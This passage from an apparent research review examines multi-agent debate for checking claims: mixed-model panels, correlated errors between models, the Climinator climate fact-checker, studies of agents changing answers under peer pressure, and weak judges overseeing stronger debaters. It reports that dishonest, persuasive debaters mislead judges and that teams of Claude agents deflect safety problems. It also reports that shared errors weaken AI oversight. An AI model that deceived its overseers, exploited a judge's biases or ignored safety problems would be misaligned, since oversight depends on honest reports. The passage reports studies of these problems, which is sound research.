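Much of that gain may have come from human help, however. For each model, the prompts included four human explanations that had each corrected one of its mistakes. Without these explanations, the panel scored 74.5%, about the same as the vote before discussion. On a set of questions about dates, the panel scored 86.7% without any such explanations, compared with 78.7% for Claude 2. That is better evidence for a mixed panel, although a vote among the three models might have produced part of the gain.

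### When a second model helps

Zhang and colleagues tested mixing models by having each agent choose randomly between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each response. They left out the angel-and-devil method, partly because it had performed poorly. Their averages cover all nine sets of questions.

| Debate method | Llama only | GPT-4o-mini only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without roles | 69.9% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
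| Three personalities | 66.5% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 69.6% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 68.4% | 75.7% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the peer debate gained 4.6 points over the average of the two models. Its gain over the better model, which someone with access to both would otherwise use, was 2.4 points. AgentVerse did worse with mixed models. GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step on its own averaged 77.0%, higher than all four mixed debates. Without the two programming sets, the mixed peer debate reached 80.0%, just below the 80.4% for a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

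When mixing models helped, it helped mainly on questions that one model's debate had answered correctly and the other's had not. A mixed panel can gain on these questions only if it settles on the correct model's answer.

Evidence for mixing models also comes from mixture of agents, a method that merges drafts without a debate. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used different models to write and merge the drafts. Their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 using only open models, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The test uses a GPT-4 judge to choose between each answer and a reference answer, so the score doesn't measure truth directly.

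Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the drafts from six different models with six drafts from the strongest one, a method they call Self-MoA. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7% in their version of the test.

Li and colleagues then used questions with known answers and three small models, one good at exam questions, one at code and one at mathematics. Six drafts from the best model for the task beat all 13 mixtures on all three tasks. On code and mathematics, even a single answer from the specialist beat every mixture. This comparison assumes that the designer knows which model suits each question. When the tasks were pooled and the mixtures were compared with one model used throughout, the best mixture scored 60.0% and the single model 59.7%.

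Li and colleagues merged 30 drafts from Qwen2 7B on exam questions, then added drafts from a second model. A model about as accurate as Qwen raised the score by around 2 points, while one 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Across their experiments, both the average quality of the drafts and their variety were associated with better results, but quality had the stronger effect.

### More right answers to choose from

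Variety can also come from a single model. Zhu and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each question and started the debate from five chosen to be as different as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama.

Final accuracy rose far less. Averaged over six sets of questions, these debates beat a plain vote among five answers by only about one point for either model, though they needed about 30 calls instead of five. On the full set of MMLU exam questions, they scored more than two points below the vote. The right answer often appeared during the debate, but the agents failed to choose it.

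Zhu and colleagues also looked at 26,624 ordinary debates and found that discussion helped slightly more when the first answers were more varied. The correlations, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, are statistically reliable, but variety explains less than 1% of the differences in gain. Debate tended to help more on harder sets of questions, where first answers vary more.

A fact-checker has few verdicts to choose from, so a debate can easily include the right one. If there are four possible verdicts, for example, four agents can each defend a different one. It is harder to give the evaluator a reason to pick the right verdict.

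### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Two models can word their answers differently and still make the same mistake, so researchers compare the mistakes directly. Error consistency, the measure in the Tribunal study, ignores whether two wrong answers are the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that takes this into account. For questions with k possible answers, a simplified version is

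CAPA = (a − c)/(1 − c), where c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

Here, a is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, p and q are their accuracies, and c is the agreement expected if their errors were independent. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to every answer. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

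Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 claims right, with four possible verdicts. They are both right on 60 claims and both wrong on 20. For CAPA, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they always choose the same wrong verdict on those 20 claims, they agree on 80 claims and CAPA is 0.58. If they always choose different wrong verdicts, they agree on 60 and CAPA is 0.17. Error consistency is 0.52 in both cases.

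When two agents in a debate reach the same wrong verdict, their agreement looks like independent confirmation, whereas different wrong verdicts at least reveal that something is in dispute.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

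Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did accurate models in general. On the second leaderboard, agreement was only 2 points higher for models that shared a developer, but about 14 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for a shared developer, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for higher accuracy.

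Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The best models to combine in a panel are equally accurate ones that fail on different questions, and these seem to get harder to find as models improve.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of this trend. Li and colleagues used a version of MMLU that people had re-annotated because the original contained mistakes. If the key is wrong, the best models will agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of roughly 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which could reflect a common misconception or a faulty key.

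Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so any forecasters' errors will correlate when events are hard to predict. Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any false belief.

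Shared mistakes also bias the evaluator. Kim and colleagues found that a model whose answers are used as the key for marking other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts the errors they share. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. Even among equally accurate models, judges gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5 72B gave a small Qwen model 71% and Llama 3.1 70B 67%, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

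Choosing an evaluator from another company is therefore not enough, as the Tribunal's results with Gemma as auditor also suggest. PROClaim's three different judges beat a single judge, but three copies of one judge might have too. A designer can test candidate models on a few hundred claims with known verdicts to see which ones make different mistakes.

### Climinator and its four libraries

Climinator, a system for checking climate claims, gives its advocates different sources. Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues describe it in *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024), which later appeared in the journal *npj Climate Action* as *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (2025). One advocate uses the latest assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), another uses some reports from the World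 Meteorological Organization (WMO), and the other two search large collections of scientific abstracts. The advocates assess the claim and are not required to defend it. A mediator, which is the evaluator, combines their verdicts and sends them questions if they disagree.

The preprint's main test used 170 claims that scientists had assessed for the website Climate Feedback. The table shows how many verdicts were correct on a detailed scale of seven labels and on a simple scale of "correct" or "incorrect". A missing verdict counts as an error.

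| | Right on seven labels | Right on two labels | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 83 | 160 | 3 |
| IPCC advocate | 101 | 156 | 7 |
| WMO advocate | 69 | 117 | 43 |
| Advocate with general climate abstracts | 80 | 142 | 12 |
| Advocate with leading scientists' abstracts | 86 | 140 | 18 |
| Climinator with all four advocates | 107 | 165 | 0 |

Climinator scored 165 out of 170, or 97%, but a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 92%, because the scientists' verdicts on 156 of the claims count as "incorrect". Climinator recognised 12 of the 14 correct claims, and GPT-4 without any documents was only five claims behind.

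Results on the seven-label scale are better evidence that using sources helps. Climinator got 24 more claims right than GPT-4 alone. But the IPCC advocate alone got 18 more than GPT-4, so the other three collections and the mediator added only six. A single agent that could search all four collections might have done as well as Climinator, but Leippold and colleagues did not test one.

Having several sources made it easier to reach a verdict. For the claim that the Amazon is close to turning from rainforest into savannah, the WMO advocate found evidence of drying but nothing about a tipping point. The other three advocates found support for the claim, and the mediator chose "mostly accurate". Climate Feedback had called the claim "imprecise", partly because the study behind it did not support such urgency. These three advocates agreed on the general risk, but this did not settle whether the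 claim represented the study fairly.

A second test used 163 claims from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths. Climinator got 161 right and GPT-4 got 137. Most of the gap comes from 19 claims on which GPT-4 gave no verdict. The site provides no labels, so Leippold and colleagues had GPT-4, the same kind of model they were testing, derive them from the site's explanations.

The mediator reached a verdict on each of these claims without asking a follow-up question, so no debate took place and the scores measure only the documents and the mediator.

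### Adding a climate denialist

To provoke disagreement, Leippold and colleagues added an advocate that relied on two reports by the NIPCC, a group that rejects mainstream climate science. According to *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, they did this to make the system more robust against misleading arguments. They also changed the mediator's prompt for this test so that it would only mediate between the advocates and not use its own knowledge.

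On its own, the denialist advocate got 53 of the 170 Climate Feedback claims right on the two-label scale. When it joined the other four advocates, 25 claims needed follow-up questions from the mediator, and the system got 162 right after a second round. Because the other four might have outvoted the denialist, the researchers also ran it against the IPCC advocate alone. This time 64 claims needed a second round, but the final score was again 162.

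The denialist advocate did not improve on the original system, which got 165 verdicts right. The test instead shows that the system resisted a misleading source, even with only one advocate on the other side.

Leippold and colleagues interpret this as a debate converging on the scientific consensus. The IPCC passages may have been more convincing. But the mediator also runs on GPT-4, which got 160 claims right without reading anything, and telling a model to ignore its prior knowledge doesn't remove it. Climate Feedback publishes its assessments, so GPT-4's training data may even have included the verdicts. The experiment can't show whether the mediator judged the evidence well or relied on what GPT-4 had learned in training.

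Another result suggests that what the model learned in training may have influenced the advocates too. Leippold and colleagues took 81 claims from the summary of an NIPCC report and gave them to the advocate that relied on the NIPCC's reports. It rated none of them "correct" and four "mostly accurate", and it found too little information to judge 58. A claim in a report's summary should usually have some support in the report, whether or not it is true, so either the search failed to find the passages or the model did not treat them as support. In both cases, the advocate made a weaker case for the denialist side than its documents allowed. Leippold and colleagues instead see the result as a sign of how weak the denialist case is.

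On climate change, the consensus is a good guide to the truth, so a mediator that simply recalls the consensus from its training will usually be right. It could go wrong on claims where the consensus is missing, recent or mistaken. Researchers could test this with findings published after the model's training, or with invented studies that support a different advocate each time. A mediator that weighs evidence would change its verdict when the studies supported a different advocate.

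### Which differences are worth paying for

Of the three kinds of diversity, using different sources has the best support, because new evidence can settle an objection that argument alone can't. Climinator's gain on the detailed labels is consistent with PROClaim's results with and without search. New documents help only if they bear on the disputed point and the evaluator can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Neither experiment shows that separate agents have to read the documents, so a designer should first try giving all the documents to one agent.

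If no more evidence is available, adding a second model is more likely to help than adding a second role, provided the second model is about as accurate as the first and makes its errors on different claims. The panel should then be tested against a vote among the better model's own answers. The mixed debates of Zhang and colleagues did not beat such a vote. Adding a role takes only a line in a prompt, but it has the weakest evidence behind it.

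## Transcript studies: when agents change their answers, and why

Adding a model or a role to a debate helps only if an argument leads an agent to change a wrong verdict. Final scores don't show whether that happened, so some researchers record each agent's answers before, during and after the debate. Some of these researchers find that agents almost never change their answers, while others find that agents change them far too easily.

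### Repairs, damage and answering twice

The simplest measure is the share of answers that change. It combines changes from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another, such as from "supported" to "refuted" when the right verdict is "not enough evidence".

Researchers also record how strongly an agent's replies express agreement with the other side and how confident the agent is. They can measure confidence by a figure the model gives in its reply or by the probability it assigns to each word as it writes.

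None of these measures shows what caused a change. Models often change an answer just because somebody asks again, so a good study includes a control in which agents answer a second time without reading any argument.

Studies of convergence also need a control in which agents don't see one another's answers. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three small models make numerical forecasts for 20 economic events over two rounds. In two ordinary forms of debate, the forecasts moved closer together, but not reliably more than in the control. Only a version in which a judge model silenced the lowest-ranked agent produced clearly more convergence, and dropping a forecast can shrink the spread by itself. The study did not measure whether the forecasts were right.

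### Stated disagreement without a change of answer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compares what agents say about each other's arguments with the answers they hold. The test used 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Two or three agents each chose an answer, then replied to one another for four or five turns. At each turn, the agent received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and stated its current choice. The other agents saw only the reply.

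Tone had a large effect on how much agents said they agreed. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones, depending on the committee. These ratings matched the text of the replies fairly well, since a model from another developer that hadn't seen them gave the same rating 82% to 92% of the time. Agents also disagreed more when they came from different developers. In hostile turns between two agents, pairs from different developers leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model.

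Agents rarely changed their answers. In debates between two agents, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the committees, an agent's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Qian then secretly instructed one agent in each mixed pair to oppose the other's conclusion. After this change, 76.0% of recipients leaned towards disagreement in their next reply, up from 25.7%, but 7.7% changed their answer, barely more than the 6.4% in ordinary debates.

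Arguments had some effect even when agents didn't change their answers. Qian had agents rate their own earlier written position from 1 to 7, once after reading the other agent's argument and once after reading neutral filler of similar length. When both sides were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B kept its answer but became less sure of its reasons, with an average rating of 6.7 after the filler and 5.8 after the argument. The other model tested this way, Inkling, barely changed its rating.

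An agent's own earlier answer seems to affect its final answer more than anything the other agent writes. Qwen gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once its own earlier answer was in the prompt. Later arguments barely changed that probability.

Opinion questions are useful for separating what agents say from what they choose, because they have no correct answer on which both could converge. For the same reason, they can't show whether a changed answer corrects an error or introduces one. They also lack evidence like the smoking table, which could settle a dispute. An agent may reasonably keep its opinion about university education after hearing a good argument, but it would be wrong to keep a causal verdict on coffee after seeing that table. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would ignore a sound objection to a factual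 claim.

In one debate where an agent did change its answer, the other agent had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information instead of relying on different models or tones, but has not tested this.

### Debates that make the vote worse

Agents can change their answers far too readily on questions that have right answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, debated for two rounds and voted, and the researchers repeated this with five random samples. The table compares the vote on the first answers with the vote after debate for five of the groups.

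| Group | Common sense | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

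Debate lowered the accuracy of the agents' vote in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the largest losses are not. Accuracy also fell in five of the six comparisons where two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated with one weaker model, though by no more than 2.2 points.

On exam questions, debate raised the score of the group with one of each model by 5.6 points. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on those questions, 19 points above the group's final score. Debate recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by including the two weaker models in the vote.

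Wynn and colleagues report that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading the others' reasoning, and that they tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one dishonest but persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

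### Separating peer pressure from second thoughts

Agents may change their answers without any pressure from one another, so a drop in accuracy after debate doesn't prove that they gave in. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of change in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, the researchers asked every agent again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other four answers, and seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

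| | Answers changed | Accuracy of single agents | Accuracy of the group's vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.3% | 4,469 |
| Saw the others' answers | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.3% | 7,019 |

The first two columns cover only the disputed questions, and the last two cover all 4,900.

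More than a third of the answers changed when agents reconsidered alone. Without this control, many of those changes would have looked like effects of debate. Reading the others' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it did not make the group's vote more accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the group's verdict on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens.

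Hao and colleagues then sorted the changes by what it took to produce them.

| When the agent changed its answer | Changes | Repairs | Damage | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but to a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading the reasoning, again to a peer's answer | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

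The 960 changes in the second row come from 3,277 answers that agents had kept after reconsidering, so peers changed 29.3% of these stable answers without giving any reasons. The third row is the closest to what debate should do, because only the arguments changed these agents' answers. Slightly more of these changes went from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct, though the difference could be chance.

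One explanation is that 49.2% of the stable agents that started with a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. In another test, Hao and colleagues set the four peers' answers. Agents were right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone peer with the right answer made little difference, which is discouraging for a design that relies on one challenger to overturn a majority.

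Agents were somewhat more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Among agents whose first answers had equal peer support, those that started wrong adopted an available right answer 33.1% of the time, and those that started right adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time. Showing agents their peers' reasoning as well raised these rates to 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap stayed at about eight or nine points, so the reasoning made agents more willing to switch but not more selective. The gap itself may not reflect good judgement, since agents with wrong answers may have been less sure of them to begin with.

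Models adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible explanation. The researchers told each model that it had already given the right answer, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time without an explanation and 87.0% of the time with one. The rates were 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o's rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions on which it had already shown signs of giving in.

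Another test used an explanation that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing. GPT-4o adopted the answer 78.2% of the time with this explanation, compared with 64.8% when the answer was simply asserted to be correct, while DeepSeek's rate fell from 23.8% to 11.8%. Some models seem better than others at recognising an empty argument, which an evaluator must be able to do when a challenger has to object to everything.

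### Why agents can look both stubborn and pliable

The results of Qian and of Hao and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because their percentages describe different sets of answers. Qian counted every agent, including those that agreed from the start and had no reason to change their answers. Hao and colleagues counted only agents on disputed questions. If their agents would have kept their answers on the undisputed questions, the 2,436 changes after seeing peers' answers would be 9.9% of all 24,500 first answers, leaving about 90% unchanged, much as in Qian's debates.

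Qian's agents also changed their answers more often when someone had disagreed with them. Qian's figures imply that after a reply leaning towards disagreement, agents changed their choice in about a fifth of turns when all the models came from one developer and about a ninth when they didn't. Agents that strongly agreed with the objection changed their choice in all 35 cases in the single-developer group and in 11 of 20 in the mixed group. This is unsurprising, since an agent that strongly agrees with an objection to its own answer is already close to changing it.

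The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. Wynn and colleagues told agents to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer, which invites a change. Qian's agents stated their choice while replying to the other side. On a set of difficult science questions, 8.8% of answers changed when Hao and colleagues simply asked agents to answer again without showing them peers' responses, and 16.7% changed when they asked agents to reconsider.

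Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Agents that rarely change their answers can be in the same debate as agents that often do. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often agents named another agent's reasoning as the cause of a changed verdict. Qwen-VL attributed 882 of its changes to GPT-4.1 and 324 to Grok. Grok changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three. The reasons agents give may not be the real ones, but an inaccurate agent that rarely changes its verdict can still sway one that changes easily.

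### Choosing whom each agent reads

If agents follow majorities too readily, a designer could limit which answers they see. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, call the problem "blind conformity", meaning that agents in the minority give up their own reasoning to join the majority. After each round of debate in their system, DEAR, a small trained program selects which peers each agent will read, and a second program adjusts how random the agent's next answer will be.

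The first program scores each pair of agents from 0 to 1 by averaging the similarity of their conclusions and the similarity of their reasoning. An agent's tendency to consult a peer is that peer's score divided by the sum of all its peers' scores plus the number of agents. If there are three agents and one agent's two peers score 0.9 and 0.3, its tendencies to consult them are 0.9/4.2 and 0.3/4.2, or 0.21 and 0.07. The remaining 0.71 counts as uncertainty. The program uses these numbers to learn when to connect two agents, and receives a reward whenever the final answer is right.

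| Average over four sets of questions, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Majority vote | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote among 16 answers from one agent | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| DEAR | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR beat the larger vote with fewer tokens, which few debate systems manage. It was the only one of the four systems trained on questions with known answers, although three of the four test sets differed from the training questions. Accuracy fell when agents read all of their peers and when they read none, so which peers an agent reads seems to matter.

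Similarity alone can't identify which agent is right. Suppose two agents overlook smoking and a third mentions it. Their scores may look like those of two careful agents and a confused one. The program has to learn in training which patterns tend to lead to right answers, and those patterns may not carry over to scientific claims. Wu and colleagues mainly report accuracy and cost, which don't show how many correct minority answers the system protected.

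Just making agents less likely to change their answers doesn't improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to think independently. In that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Confidence and the quality of an argument

Another option is to give more weight to confident agents, which helps only if confident arguments are better. Models already seem to do this in some debates. In *CRAwDAD*, for example, they were more likely to concede to a confident opponent.

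Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested part of this with debates about essay scores. GPT-4o-mini played both the advocate (the "Constructor") and the challenger (the "Auditor"). The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to each word fragment it wrote. GPT-5-mini rated how well each argument followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

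Confidence correlated weakly with rated quality, averaging 0.335 for the advocate and 0.177 for the challenger. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each kind of rating. Confidence was more useful for spotting serious failures. Ranking one failed and one sound argument by confidence would put them in the right order about 80% of the time for the advocate and 63% for the challenger, compared with 50% by chance.

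The advocate was also more confident than the challenger through most of its argument. Keramati and colleagues suggest that criticism can go in more directions than support, which makes the next word harder to predict. An evaluator that weighted arguments by this kind of confidence would tend to favour the advocate, even when the challenger was right.

Despite the title, the results don't show whether more confident answers are more likely to be correct. The researchers propose to test this on mathematics and factual questions, but their experiments cover only essay scoring and compare confidence with another model's assessment of the reasoning.

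### When a group moves towards the truth

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tried to find out which parts of a debate a group needs in order to improve. Four models, ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each of four rounds, every agent criticised every other agent's answers, then revised its own. The prompts told critics to point out errors, so each agent acted as a challenger to the other three.

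In the normal debate, the group's performance improved and the models' scores moved closer together. Pecher then changed one element at a time.

- When the critics supplied irrelevant text, the larger models stayed level and the smaller ones got worse.
- When each model revised alone, the scores stayed nearly constant.
- When the instructions told agents not to revise, three of the four stayed level, though one improved anyway.

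These controls make it unlikely that a longer prompt or a second attempt produced the gain. In a separate test, groups of four identical models did not improve at any model size, and the groups of small and medium models declined slightly. Groups of different small models also got worse. The gain therefore seems to require different models, at least some of them competent.

The weaker models may have adopted the strongest one's answers. On ten questions that Pecher read closely, the largest model got one or two fewer answers right per round in debate than when revising alone, while the others usually got more right. Pecher's controls also don't include a vote on the first answers, so it is unclear whether the discussion made the group more accurate than that vote would have been.

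Pecher also coded the criticism on those ten questions, counting it as valid if it supported the right answer. The figures imply that the agent's next answer was right about 90% of the time after valid criticism and 53% of the time after invalid criticism. This fits the idea that good arguments lead to good revisions, but question difficulty is a confounder. On an easy question, such as where Barack Obama was born, critics will support the right answer and the agent will give it, whether or not it reads their criticism.

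In some transcripts, an agent defended a wrong answer for several rounds before giving it up. In others, a wrong majority led an agent that had been right to change its answer. The hardest questions were ones that reasoning could not answer, such as the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*. On these, the agents did not engage with one another's arguments because each had only its memory to cite. Another round would probably not help, since even in Ji's panel, where the agents had evidence to read, second-round arguments mostly repeated those from the first.

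### Giving one agent responsibility

Agents may also fail to object because they leave it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of Claude agents can behave less safely than a single agent. Part of the cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which agents check less and more often ignore or deflect a problem. Having the agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did giving the team a shared document of safety requirements.

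The study covers only Claude models, and the agents were doing software and consulting work, not checking scientific claims. Even so, it suggests a reason to appoint a challenger besides the arguments it might win. Agents working as peers can each assume that another has checked for confounders, but a challenger explicitly assigned to check for them can't.

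## Experiments with human judges and weaker model judges

Evaluators who know less than the debaters have the most trouble telling a sound objection from an empty one. Irving and colleagues designed debate for such evaluators, on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Since 2023, researchers have tested debate with people and weaker language models as evaluators, calling both "judges".

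### Stories that the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge by letting only the debaters read a science-fiction story. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team.

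The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right half the time. Each consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, which kept the amount of text equal between the two methods.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy with debate | Judge's accuracy with consultancy |
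|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people argued (p = 0.04), but there was no clear difference when GPT-4 argued. GPT-4 quoted little of the story and was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, so an opponent had more to correct.

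Judges also stated how sure they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said "50/50" at the start and stopped would score −1, while one who finished 95% sure of the wrong answer would score −4.3 or lower. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and ranged from −1.16 to −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50/50 at the start and stopping, even though most verdicts were right.

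Michael and colleagues then read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. They argue that more skilled advisers would worsen the first problem but reduce the second. The comparison between debate and consultancy is imperfect because they added consultancy about four months after data collection began, and the participants changed over that time.

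### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with stronger model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the one it rated most persuasive.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

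This time debate clearly beat consultancy for both kinds of judge. But a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed only about three fifths of the gap between a judge with neither the text nor a debate and one with the text. A fact-checking system can usually give its evaluator the passages, and on these figures that improves accuracy more than a debate about passages the evaluator can't see.

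The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments. Model judges became less accurate when the quotations were removed from the debates, but more accurate when the arguments were removed, because free argument mostly helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. They also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

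They then asked whether persuasive debaters lead judges away from the truth. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated each one by how often it won, regardless of which answer was right. Judges were more accurate when they watched debates between copies of a higher-rated debater. Every debater found the right answer easier to defend than the wrong one, and this advantage grew with skill. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. The models had been trained to be honest and started out bad at defending wrong answers, so selecting for persuasion probably improved their defense of wrong answers most. In a debate, this improvement is canceled out because the opponent gets better too.

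Model judges had weaknesses that a debater could exploit. They favored longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They could also reverse a verdict when the two answers swapped places, with confidence above 98% both times. Human judges were less confident than their accuracy justified. If they abstained whenever their confidence was below 75%, they would still decide 65% of the questions and get 94% of those right.

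### When the judge can see the evidence

Most of debate's success with weaker judges depends on the debaters having a text that the judge cannot see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic tasks with no hidden text. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with judges answering alone, debate reliably improved accuracy only when there was a hidden text. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

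Consultancy is also easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer and so defends a wrong one only when the model itself is wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate mainly with open consultancy. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic then said whether it thought the solution was right, and a weaker judge who could see the whole task decided whether the solution was correct.

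| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
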